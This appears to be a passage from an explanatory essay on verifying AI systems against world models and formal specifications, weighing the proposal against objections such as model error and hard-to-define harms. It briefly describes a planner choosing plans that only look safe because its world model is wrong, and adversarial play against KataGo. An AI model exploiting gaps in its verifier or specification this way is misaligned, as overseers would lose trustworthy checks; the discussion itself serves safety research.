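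The world model only has to describe what is relevant to the specification. Suppose a language model proposes a schedule of valve settings for a chemical plant. The world model has to cover temperatures, pressures and reactions, and the specification might say that the pressure must never exceed a limit. A verifier could check each schedule before the plant uses it, without analysing the language model, just as the shields discussed earlier did not require verifying a large policy. The proposal also asks for the world model to over-approximate where feasible, so that it includes every effect relevant to the specification.

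This would restore the final check missing from the Go and language experiments. A proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided the world model includes their effects. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach can apply to systems with some randomness.

### Objections to the proposal

An exact proof can still rest on a wrong model. Suppose a verifier shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some important way is p. Then

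the probability of harm ≤ ε + p.

If ε is one in a billion and p is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. The proposal allows several world models or a distribution over them, which can account for known uncertainty but does not help if they all omit the same danger.

Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety. Errors in observations, memory, plan evaluation or the execution of actions can also lead to unsafe decisions. Planning can make such errors matter more. A planner that tries thousands of plans may settle on one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it, much as the Go attackers steered games towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

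Over-approximation reduces this risk by including more possible outcomes, but it makes proofs harder to find. Suppose an AI system writes messages to people, and the world model includes every reaction a person could have. Some of those reactions are harmful whatever the message is, so the verifier would reject every message. If engineers exclude the unlikely reactions, the system becomes usable, but the guarantee depends on their judgement of how people will react.

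Specifications for this kind of task are also difficult to write. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, people sometimes disagreed about whether a single sentence described an injury, and a third person had to decide. Terms such as "manipulation" or "serious harm" are at least as hard to define. A system can satisfy an incomplete definition and still cause the harm it was meant to exclude. Even with a good model and specification, verification would get harder as the number of inputs and steps grew, as it does for much smaller policies.

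Supporters can answer that world models should be designed for verification from the start. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it. The verifier would work on the abstraction, and the agent would detect and correct deviations from its specification as it gained experience. The paper cites existing methods that measure the error of an abstraction or guarantee that a policy update is safe. These methods support parts of the plan, but the complete system is still a proposal.

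The objections are weakest for tasks like running the chemical plant, where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and agree on limits. They are strongest for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because its effects depend on what those people believe and do. A company could use verified systems for tasks like running the plant and still have to rely on searches for failures in a general assistant.
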